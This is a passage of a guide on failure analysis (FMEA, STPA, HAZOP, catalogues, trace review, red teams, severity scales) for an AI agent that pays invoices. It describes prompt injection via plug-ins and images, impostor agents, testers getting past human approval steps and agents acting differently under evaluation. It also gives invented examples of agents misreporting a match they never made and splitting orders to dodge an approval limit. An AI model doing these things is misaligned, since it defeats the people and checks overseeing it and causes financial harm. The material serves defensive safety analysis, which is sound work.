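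The Google engineers illustrate this with an outage from 2021. One of Google's programs reduced the computing resources reserved for a service whenever the service consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller share. Google delayed such reductions for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one was told about this one, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. The engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program's calculations and less to the figures it received.

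This matters for the few days' delay between scheduling and payment that the invoice company relies on for F2. The delay does little good unless a clerk gets a list of pending payments with anything unusual marked.

STPA can produce a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions, which can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratio, the invoice agent's four tool actions would yield 16 unsafe control actions and 64 loss scenarios, not counting those involving actions by the clerk and the finance director.

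### STPA applied to language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a person's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. The agent may both read the calendar and send the email, and no attacker is involved. The harm comes from information passing from the calendar tool to the email tool.

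To find such hazards, they list everyone the agent affects, including the colleagues, and what each of them values. They turn each value into a possible loss, so that privacy becomes a leak of private information. They then work out which behaviour could cause the loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Finally they translate these into rules about data and the order of tool calls, which software outside the agent can enforce. The rules come in four types, shown here with examples from the invoice workflow:

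| Rule | Effect | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Software refuses the action | A payment to an account that no clerk has confirmed |
| Mustlist | One action has to follow another | A notice to the clerk after every change of bank details |
| Allowlist | The action goes ahead without confirmation | Reading an invoice |
| Confirmation | A person decides | A payment above the fixed limit |

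Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a run of successful tests, but it applies only to the model, and only if every piece of data is labelled correctly. If the appointment is wrongly labelled "public", the rule lets it through. The researchers planned to enforce the rules on a real agent but had not yet done so.

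*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a different kind of AI workflow, a tool that uses a language model to help engineers with safety analysis. The paper treats the model, the programs that check its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a model call that is never logged and a report that is emailed while errors remain unresolved. Both arise in the software around the model, so they can occur however good the model is. The invoice company would have a similar problem if its agent could schedule a payment while a clerk's query about the invoice was still open.

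These papers show that STPA can identify plausible hazards in agent workflows and, in the calendar case, produce rules precise enough for a computer to check. Neither paper shows that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a simpler method from the chemical industry. Analysts take a quantity that the process should deliver, such as the flow through a pipe, and apply a short list of guide words to it. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts using HAZOP start from deviations, where FMEA teams start from failures. Applied to the payment for one invoice, five common guide words give:

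- No: the supplier receives nothing.
- More: the supplier receives too much, through a misread amount (F3) or a second payment (F2).
- Less: the supplier receives too little.
- Other than: the money goes to a different account (F1) or in the wrong currency.
- Late: the money arrives after the due date.

Applying "no" to the match leads to F4. The method's main attraction is that a clerk with no knowledge of failure analysis can use it after a few minutes' explanation. However, the result depends on choosing the right quantities, and the method helps little with deviations that matter only in combination.

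### The argument between the methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that FMEA, HAZOP and other traditional methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. They also argue on theoretical grounds that FMEA's assumptions no longer hold for systems full of software. FMEA teams study parts separately and then add up the results, which works if the parts behave independently and act the same in isolation as they do together. Leveson and Thomas say this was true of much of the electromechanical equipment of the past.

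The theory is persuasive for agents, which choose their next action based on everything they have read so far. The comparisons deserve more caution, because Leveson and Thomas are promoting the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details. Sulaman, a computer scientist at Lund University, and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results.

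The evidence on how much work STPA takes is also mixed. The Google engineers found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems with a few weeks of engineers' work per analysis, which they call relatively little effort. A company with one invoice agent might consider that a lot. Google has also been adapting the pure form of STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of a Google podcast.

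The reasons to use FMEA are largely practical. Auditors and engineers in many industries know it, and each row of the table ends with an action and a named owner. Younus and colleagues warn that organisations often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise, but they can just as easily produce a long list of STPA scenarios and never use it.

Much of the dispute is about whether the worst accidents begin with a part that fails or with parts that interact badly. The invoice workflow has both kinds of problem, since F3 is a reading error and F2 is a feedback problem. A sensible approach would be to run an FMEA on the whole workflow and add STPA for the two actions that can send money to the wrong place, changing bank details and scheduling payments. HAZOP guide words can help the FMEA team when it runs out of ideas.

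### Whether two teams find the same failures

All these methods depend on what a few people happen to think of. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams carried out an FMEA in 2009 on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into much the same steps, and each identified 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed about two-thirds of what the other found. The teams' ratings also differed markedly, so they set different priorities.

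Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the two hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, the most frequently reported failure. Neither team had listed it, which is striking even though staff don't report every incident. People who picture a process step by step may find it easier to imagine someone doing a step badly than skipping it. A guide word such as "no", or the STPA heading "not providing", might have prompted the teams to consider missed doses.

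*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a replication, though it compared two methods. Two groups of five, matched by profession, assessed a London clinic service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, using the same process map and the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA for health care and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise, which uses prompts much as HAZOP does, and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list had even a partial match on the other. The FMEA group gave its top rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of these had a full match on the other group's list.

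Since the groups differed in method, time and members, the study cannot show which of these caused the disagreement. Potts and colleagues did use the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed, with a technique that biologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ risks, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

The less two groups' lists overlap, the larger the estimated total number of risks. From lists of 72 and 61 risks with an overlap of about 23, counting partial matches as half, they estimated a total of about 190, of which the two groups had found about 110. The same formula gives a total of about 140 for the antibiotic teams, who had found 83. If these estimates are right, two groups working for hours found a little under 60% of the risks in each case.

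Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Both groups will think of the obvious risks, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also covers only risks within the scope of the map. Earlier investigations at the warfarin service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a main source of danger, but it hardly appeared on either list because the map stopped at the edge of the service. An invoice team whose map started at the agent's inbox could miss the supplier's hacked email account in the same way.

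Some disagreement about how to rank failure modes reflects real differences between workplaces. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* covered a form of whole-body radiotherapy at two institutions. Rankings varied by profession and by institution, and the differences between institutions often coincided with differences in how they worked. A company therefore shouldn't copy another company's worksheet, even if both use the same agent.

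The invoice company could have two small groups list failure modes separately for an afternoon and then merge their lists. This takes little more staff time than one long meeting with everybody, and the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many failure modes both groups missed. The company should also check the merged list against records of past payment errors, including errors clerks made before it introduced the agent.

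### Drafts written by language models

A language model can produce a first draft of an FMEA in minutes. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, tested general-purpose models on diagrams of several car systems. The models had to identify the components and signals, suggest failure modes and causes, and score severity, likelihood and detection. Compared with answers that experienced safety experts had validated, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70% to 90% accurate on the scores. Poor diagrams made the results noticeably worse, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure.

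The hospital studies make the agreement figures for the scores hard to interpret. If two competent teams give markedly different scores, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may just share that team's habits. A model can also draw on decades of documented failures for cars, but not for invoice agents. The weakness in detection matters most for a failure like F4, where the company has no control and needs somebody to invent one.

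Language models may be more useful for working through a tedious checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to software built around machine learning, checking whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper found language models effective at exploring these possibilities systematically. People then review the results and decide what to change.

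The invoice team will probably do better if it writes its own list of failures before asking the model for one. If people start from the model's fluent draft of 50 failures, they may spend the meeting correcting its wording, and the clerk who knows that one supplier always sends its invoices twice may never mention it.

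## Finding failure modes from catalogues, test runs and red teams

The invoice team's worksheet lists only the failures its members could think of. Hospital records suggest that such a list may miss delays and scheduling problems. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre with two years of incident reports. The team of seven had listed 36 failure modes, and most of its top-ranked ones concerned planning, checking and aiming the radiation. Of the 38 incidents, 13 matched nothing on the list, including six delays and three problems with appointment times.

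The antibiotic teams similarly overlooked dull failures, such as missed doses. Asking colleagues to review the list may not help much. Shebl and colleagues sent the finished antibiotic analysis to 56 staff, with weekly reminders for three weeks, and three replied. One of them did point out important failures missing from the analysis, such as not checking for allergies.

An AI team can also find failure modes by reading catalogues of failures that others have recorded, studying traces of its own agent, and hiring a red team, which is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission.

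### Microsoft's taxonomy

In April 2025, Microsoft published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a catalogue of agent failures sorted by type, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It drew on interviews with outside developers, threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how) with other groups at the company, and the AI red team's early tests of Microsoft's own agents. The paper describes the work as an FMEA of existing agents and of designs they expected to see, so much of the first version was a forecast.

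Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems has 27 entries. Sixteen are security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and 11 are safety failures, which typically harm users or society. Ten can occur only in agents, such as an impostor agent that other agents accept as genuine. The other 17 also affect simpler AI systems but matter more when the AI can act. Each entry includes a short scenario. In the one for misinterpreted instructions, a user discussing one record in a database table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

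Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* introduced version 2.0 in June 2026, after a year of red-team tests on deployed systems. Agents had changed in the meantime. Some now operated a computer through its screen, and many connected to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, whose related software had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. The new version adds seven categories:

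- A plug-in, prompt template or tool description from an outside supplier contains instructions that change what the agent does.
- An attacker redirects the agent to a different goal while its work still resembles the assigned task.
- One agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and another accepts the claim without checking.
- A page or image that looks harmless to a person carries instructions for an agent that works through a screen.
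- Material from early in a long session biases later decisions, though no single step looks wrong.
- A malicious tool exploits the trust that agents place in anything connected through the standard protocols.
- The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan.

The testers got past human approval steps more consistently than they exploited any other weakness, so the invoice company should not assume that a clerk's confirmation will always work as a safeguard.

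### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started from recorded runs instead of attacks. They studied seven systems in which several agents share a task, for instance with one agent writing code and another testing it. Expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed list of labels, wrote down what had gone wrong, and continued until further traces produced no new kinds of failure. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups:

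| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | The agent disobeys the task's requirements, disobeys its role, repeats a finished step, loses the conversation's history, or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask about something unclear, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts differently from its own reasoning |
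| Checking the result | The agents stop too early, check too little, or check wrongly |

Cemri and colleagues then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces, mostly with a language model. The most frequent failures were repeating steps (about 16%), taking actions that did not match the agent's reasoning (13%), failing to recognise when to stop (12%) and not following the task's requirements (12%).

To test whether the labels meant the same thing to different people, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

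κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 90 of 100 traces, and would have agreed on 60 by chance, then κ = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The annotators reached 0.88. κ was 0.79 in a check on systems not used to build the taxonomy, and 0.77 between the language model and the human annotators. These high values show that people can learn to apply the labels consistently, but not that the list is complete, since two annotators can agree perfectly while using a list that omits the worst failure.

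Cemri and colleagues do not call MAST exhaustive, and later work has found gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to fit three failures of forecasting agents into it. Two fitted well, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, did not clearly belong in any category. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that MAST mainly covers design faults, such as ambiguous prompts and weak checking, and needs a companion list for failures that give no sign. MAST's percentages also describe older models, so a company that uses its labels should count its own failures.

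### The six-agency guidance

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks of agents into five categories. They are broad, and a team can use them best as prompts for questions about its own workflow:

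| Category | What goes wrong | A question for the invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | Can the agent delete a supplier? |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | Does the payment software check every payment, or only the login? |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its task in an unintended way, or somebody manipulates it | Would the agent alter an order to make an invoice match? |
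| Structure | An error spreads through connected agents, tools and outside components | What happens to later steps if the scanning software returns false figures? |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why an action happened | Can anyone tell the agent's edits from a clerk's? |

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invoice workflow. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs attribute the actions to the trusted agent. An invoice team should therefore check whether its tool list omits small components, such as the program that converts scans to text.

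The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the invoice agent could read and match invoices, but it probably should not change bank details or schedule payments.

### Failures between agents

If the invoice company later added a second agent to check the first, it would face failures that neither agent has alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Their report for Australia's Gradient Institute covers agents that a single organisation controls and focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

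Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes. One agent's errors can cascade through the others. Messages can lose or change their meaning. Agents built on the same or similar models can share the same blind spots. Agents can reinforce a confident but wrong claim until they all agree on it. They can act on false assumptions about what other agents know or will do. They can also work against each other when their targets conflict.

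The report's invented examples make these easier to recognise. In one, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. In another example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while a second tries to save cash. The second requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

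Shared blind spots matter most for a checking agent. If both agents use the same model and the first misreads a smudged scan, the second may well misread it too, and the company will take their agreement as confirmation. A different model would help somewhat, although Reid and colleagues point out that different models often have similar designs and overlapping training data. Comparing the invoice's lines with its total, or its amount with the purchase order, doesn't depend on a model.

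### F1 to F4 in two catalogues

Mapping known failures onto a catalogue is a quick way to see what the catalogue covers. Here are the four from the worksheet:

| Failure mode | Microsoft's taxonomy | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| F1: a forged message leads the agent to change bank details | Partial match: the agent acts on instructions in outside data | No attackers in the list; the nearest entries are failing to ask and checking too little |
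| F2: the agent pays twice after a timeout | No close match; the entry on exhausted resources concerns overload | Good match: the agent repeats a finished step |
| F3: the agent misreads an amount | Loose match: hallucination, meaning false information presented as fact | No entry for the misreading, only for failing to catch it |
| F4: the agent reports a match it never made | Good match: hallucination | Good match: the agent's action differs from its reasoning |

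A team using only Microsoft's list might never think of F2, and one using only MAST would probably overlook the forger in F1. Even a matching entry may cover only part of a failure. Microsoft's entry for F1 concerns an agent that cannot tell instructions from data. A fraudster posing as a supplier doesn't need to exploit that weakness, because changing bank details at a supplier's request is part of the agent's job. A company could therefore pass thorough tests for hidden instructions and still be open to an ordinary forged letter.

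For F2, "repeats a finished step" describes what the agent does but not the lost confirmation that causes it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a closer match, a collection of 63 documented incidents involving agents in production, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. It also describes a taxonomy by Greyling that sorts failures by the part of the surrounding software that engineers should repair. That taxonomy might suit F2 better, since the remedy is in the payment software.

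Microsoft's taxonomy puts F3 and F4 under the same heading, though the worksheet gives them different controls. Catalogue entries are usually too coarse to copy into the worksheet, so the team has to rewrite each one for a particular tool action.

### Whether catalogues become checklists

Companies can easily treat a catalogue as a form, marking each entry "covered" or "not applicable" and producing a document that only looks like an analysis. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which presents a newer taxonomy drawn from failed discussions between agents, warns of a related misuse, in which superficial monitoring makes an unreliable system look trustworthy. Microsoft calls its own taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each entry, developers should ask whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and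 whether any existing control would detect or prevent it.

A company can make these questions harder to skip by requiring a written reason for every "not applicable". The invoice agent reads scanned images, which can carry instructions even if they never appear on a screen. A hurried reader would still skip Microsoft's category of visual attacks, because the agent does not work through a screen. Writing down that reason would give somebody a chance to notice the mistake.

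Checklists are also useful because they can raise questions the team didn't think to ask. As with a language model's draft, the team should finish its own worksheet first, then go through the catalogue and record what it adds. If the team finds nothing to add, either its worksheet was unusually good or it didn't read the catalogue closely enough.

Catalogues also tend to grow. Microsoft reports that its year of testing disproved some of its original predictions, but it does not name them in its announcement of the new version. The new version adds categories, and Microsoft mentions no removals. A team using the catalogue may therefore spend time on failures that the testers looked for and did not find.

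Another complaint, that security teams write about attackers and neglect ordinary mistakes, is largely correct. Security failures make up 16 of the 27 entries in Microsoft's first version and all seven of the additions, while most everyday clerical errors would have to go under "hallucinations" or "misinterpretation of instructions". Three of the agencies' five main scenarios begin with a malicious person, but their accountability scenario requires only an error in a payment approval or record update that several agents handled together.

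Security teams have some reason for this emphasis, because a forger can repeat whatever works and choose the largest suppliers, while misread scans cause damage more or less at random. But a company that relied on these catalogues alone would learn a lot about hijacked agents and little about errors with credit notes, which it can find through its own test runs.

### Reading traces

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a procedure that needs little more than a spreadsheet. Like Cemri and colleagues, they adapted their procedure from qualitative research.

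The company first collects varied traces, using made-up invoices if it has no real runs yet. Someone who knows the work, such as a payments clerk, reads at least 30 and writes a plain note on each one that contains an error. The clerk then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the notes in it. The clerk keeps reading until new traces don't reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest collecting roughly 100 traces.

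Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first error in each trace, because later errors often follow from it. If the agent misreads a supplier's name, also labelling the resulting wrong match and wrong payment would make one problem look like three. This rule can miss a second, unrelated error in the same trace, so they allow reviewers to tag every independent failure where that is practical. Recording how the run ended is also useful, because a trace that begins with a trivial error may end in a wrong payment.

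After the first 30 traces, an AI model can search the rest for similar failures, and the clerk accepts or rejects its suggestions. The model needs closer supervision when it groups failures into categories. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives an example in which users complain of "lag", a model files their complaints under "performance issues", and the developers never learn that slow responses are a recurring problem. A model might similarly put double payments and late payments together under "payment problems".

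The choice of traces matters as well. If the agent gets 99% of invoices right, 100 traces picked at random will include only about one faulty invoice. The company will learn more at first from poor scans, timeouts and runs that a clerk had to correct. Here is an invented result from 100 such traces:

| First error in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| Misread figure (F3) | 9 |
| Wrong cost code | 7 |
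| Match reported but never made (F4) | 3 |
| Payment sent again after a timeout (F2) | 2 |
| Credit note read as an invoice | 2 |
| Old invoice in an email thread taken for the new one | 1 |

The last two kinds were not among F1 to F4, so each now gets its own row in the worksheet. A credit note means the supplier owes the company money, so an agent that pays it sends money in the wrong direction. The counts show which kinds of failure exist, but they are not failure rates, because the company chose traces where it expected trouble.

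The clerk can also use the table to decide when to stop reading. Dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of traces read gives a rough estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that the next trace will show a new kind. Here it is 1/100, or 1%, for further traces chosen in the same way. If five kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would be 5%, and the clerk should keep reading.

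Even then, rare failures can stay hidden. If a failure affects a share p of runs, the chance of missing it in n random traces is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure in one run out of 100, the chance of missing it in 100 traces is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a failure in one run out of 10,000, the chance is 99%, but at 20,000 invoices a month that failure would happen about twice a month.

F1 is missing from the table simply because nobody sent the agent a forged message. Reading more traces of genuine invoices would not have revealed it.

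### Red teams

The company has to let a red team attack the workflow to find out what a forger could do. It is most useful to give the team a specific harm to bring about, such as a scheduled payment to an account that no clerk has confirmed. The testers work in a sandbox, a copy of the workflow that moves no real money. The copy should include the mailbox, the clerk and the payment software. Microsoft found that some of the most effective attacks consisted of several steps, none of which looked clearly abnormal, and that testing the model alone does not reveal them.

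The agencies recommend running evaluations under different conditions, for example with other tools, more or less autonomy, or other agents present. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. The test invoices should therefore look like real ones, with the same untidy layouts and supplier greetings.

Red teams can look for ordinary failures too. The agencies' list of exercises includes chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break or delay parts of a system. For example, testers could delay the payment software's confirmation for a few minutes to see whether the agent pays twice (F2). This is much faster than waiting for a timeout to appear in a sample of traces, and it requires no hacking skills.

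How often the failure will occur depends partly on how many real attackers try and how skilled they are, so the testers' success rate is not an estimate of it. If the testers don't break in, that is only weak evidence that the workflow is secure, because they had limited time and knew they would have to stop. For each success, the worksheet should record what the testers needed beforehand, such as a supplier's real email account or just its letterhead, so that the people who later judge the likelihood of F1 can take it into account.

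## Writing a severity scale

The worksheet now lists what could go wrong, and the team has to decide how bad each failure would be. A severity scale gives everyone the same few levels to choose from, which staff can later use to sort live alerts. The scale works if two people independently pick the same level for the same row. Adjectives alone won't produce that agreement, because a treasurer who handles $50 million a month and a clerk who corrects $2,500 invoices will have different ideas of a "serious" loss.

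### The military and aviation scales

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has four levels. A failure goes into the highest level for which it fits at least one description:

| Level | Injury or illness | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant damage | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
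| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible moderate damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

Most of these boundaries depend on facts that somebody could look up, such as a lost working day or a repair bill. The environmental column is looser, because raters have to decide what "significant" means. The department raised the dollar values when it wrote this edition in 2012, so the same loss may have a higher severity level in an older analysis.

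Civil aviation uses five classes. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator gives each class a limit on how often such a failure may happen:

| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
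| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew, or physical distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people outside the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

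Engineers first rate a failure's severity, which determines how rare the failure must be. A catastrophic failure must never result from the failure of a single component. An invoice agent has no comparable record of failure rates, so combining its severity ratings with likelihood is harder.

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. One death is enough for "catastrophic" in the military standard, but the FAA requires at least two, so the death of one passenger might be only "hazardous". The FAA's definitions also overlap a little, since a failure that killed two passengers seems to fit both "multiple deaths" and "fatal injuries to a few people". A company that borrows these labels should print its own definitions beside them.

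### Judging the consequence instead of the output

Both scales grade a failure by its effects on people, property and the environment, regardless of the technical size of the fault or whether regulations require the part that failed. The FAA notes that failures of position lights, which regulations require, may be only minor, while failures of an automatic flight system, which no rule requires, may be catastrophic.

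People easily forget this principle with AI because they can read the output and tend to judge it by how well it is written. If the invoice agent sends a supplier a garbled email, the email looks terrible, but the company only has to apologize. In F2, the double payment, each payment instruction looks correct. In F3, the misread amount, the only visible error may be a misplaced decimal point.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades medical AI errors by their consequences. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments, most with different prompts or workflows, on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

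The doctors looked for hallucinations, defined as statements that the transcript did not support, and for omissions of clinically relevant facts. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
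| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. A hospital that looked only at the share of each type rated major might put most of its effort into hallucinations and neglect the type that causes most major errors.

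About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note denied a relevant fact. These are hard to spot by reading, since a note that wrongly reports no allergies is as fluent as a correct one. The severity ratings also helped the researchers choose between designs. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under an earlier prompt on the same number of notes. They judged the increase too large for the design to be useful.

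The rates apply to one old model, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software. The main text does not report how often the two doctors agreed before the senior clinician stepped in. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors can grade AI text by clinical harm than that they grade it consistently.

### The ratings of F1 to F4

The military thresholds would be of little use to the invoice company. F1, F2 and F4 would all be marginal and F3 negligible, so the scale would hardly separate them. The company needs thresholds at which its response would change, for example where it would tell the finance director or arrange a loan.

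In this invented example, it calls a loss negligible if it is under $5,000, marginal up to $250,000, critical up to $5 million, and catastrophic above that. These boundaries equal the value of two, 100 and 2,000 average invoices. The ratings are:

| Failure mode | Scenario | Loss | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: changed bank details | Payments to one supplier go to a criminal until somebody notices | $400,000 | Critical |
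| F2: double payment | The agent repeats a batch of 40 payments | $100,000 | Marginal |
| F3: misread amount | The agent misplaces a decimal point and pays $25,000 on a $2,500 invoice | $22,500 | Marginal |
| F4: match never made | 200 unmatched invoices go through to payment | $500,000 | Critical |

The scenario column is essential because the same kind of failure can fall at different severity levels. One unmatched invoice of average size would cost $2,500, which is negligible, but 200 of them would cost $500,000, which is critical. In F4, the company owed none of the money. If half of it had been for goods the company had ordered, the loss would be $250,000, at the top of the marginal level.

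### The worst credible outcome or the typical one

F3's rating depends on the size of the invoice the agent misreads. Shifting the decimal point one place to the right produces an overpayment of nine times the bill. On any invoice above about $27,800, the loss would exceed $250,000 and F3 would be critical.

Rating each failure by its typical outcome keeps the numbers realistic, but it hides the rare large losses that the scale is supposed to reveal. Rating by the worst imaginable outcome can give every failure the same top score, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. With enough bad luck, even a misread invoice could bankrupt the company.

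Most teams will do best rating each failure by its worst credible outcome, if they agree on what "credible" means. Under the FAA's rule, engineers consider circumstances that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather, but they need to combine several only if they expect them to occur together. The invoice team could assume that the agent misreads a large invoice, without also assuming that the treasurer is away and the bank's fraud department is closed.

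The team must later estimate the likelihood of the same outcome it rated. If it rates F3 for a misread $30,000 invoice, it must estimate how often the agent misplaces a decimal point on invoices that large. Using the rate of all misread amounts would greatly exaggerate the risk.

### Whether existing controls may lower the rating

F1 would look harmless if the team assumed that the clerk's telephone call always exposes the forgery. Asgari and colleagues avoided this assumption by rating each error as if nobody corrected it, much as the older military procedure does. The FAA, by contrast, lets engineers consider a crew's ability to notice a failure and respond, but they must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. They may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

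The team has two good reasons to leave the clerk's call out of the severity rating. The call already counts towards detection, so the team would be giving credit for it twice. Also, a manager who sees F1 rated "negligible" may decide that the calls are a waste of time and stop them, which would remove the reason for the low rating.

However, a severity rating should take account of controls that set a firm limit on the loss. Suppose the payment software refuses any single payment above $250,000, and staff pay larger invoices themselves. A misplaced decimal point could then cost at most $225,000, so F3 would be marginal even in the worst credible case. A rule that only sends large payments to a clerk for approval would not justify that rating, because a busy clerk may approve a mistaken payment.

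The company could therefore let a control lower the severity rating only if ordinary software enforces it and it limits the size of the loss. The worksheet should also show the rating without the control, so anyone who wants to raise the limit can see what depends on it.

### Recovery, numbers of people and slow losses

The company will probably recover most of the $100,000 from F2, since its suppliers want to keep its business, but it is unlikely to recover much of the $400,000 from F1. A scale can handle this difference in several ways. One is to separate two levels only by whether the damage can be reversed, as the military standard does for critical and catastrophic environmental damage.

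Asgari and colleagues built both expected recovery and the number of patients into a second scale of five levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. A severe injury to one patient is rated considerable if doctors expect a quick recovery and major if they don't. If several patients suffer the same injury, those ratings rise to major and catastrophic. The scale is easy to apply, but the rating is the same for two injured patients as for 2,000.

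It is simpler to rate a financial loss before subtracting any money recovered, and to note the prospects of recovery in a separate column. Otherwise the rating of F2 would depend on how honest the rater thinks the suppliers are.

Slow losses are the hardest to rate because each event is trivial. At 20,000 invoices a month, an average overpayment of $1.05 per invoice would cost about $252,000 in a year. This failure is negligible when rated per invoice but critical when rated over a year. The FAA gives a related warning that failures that are minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

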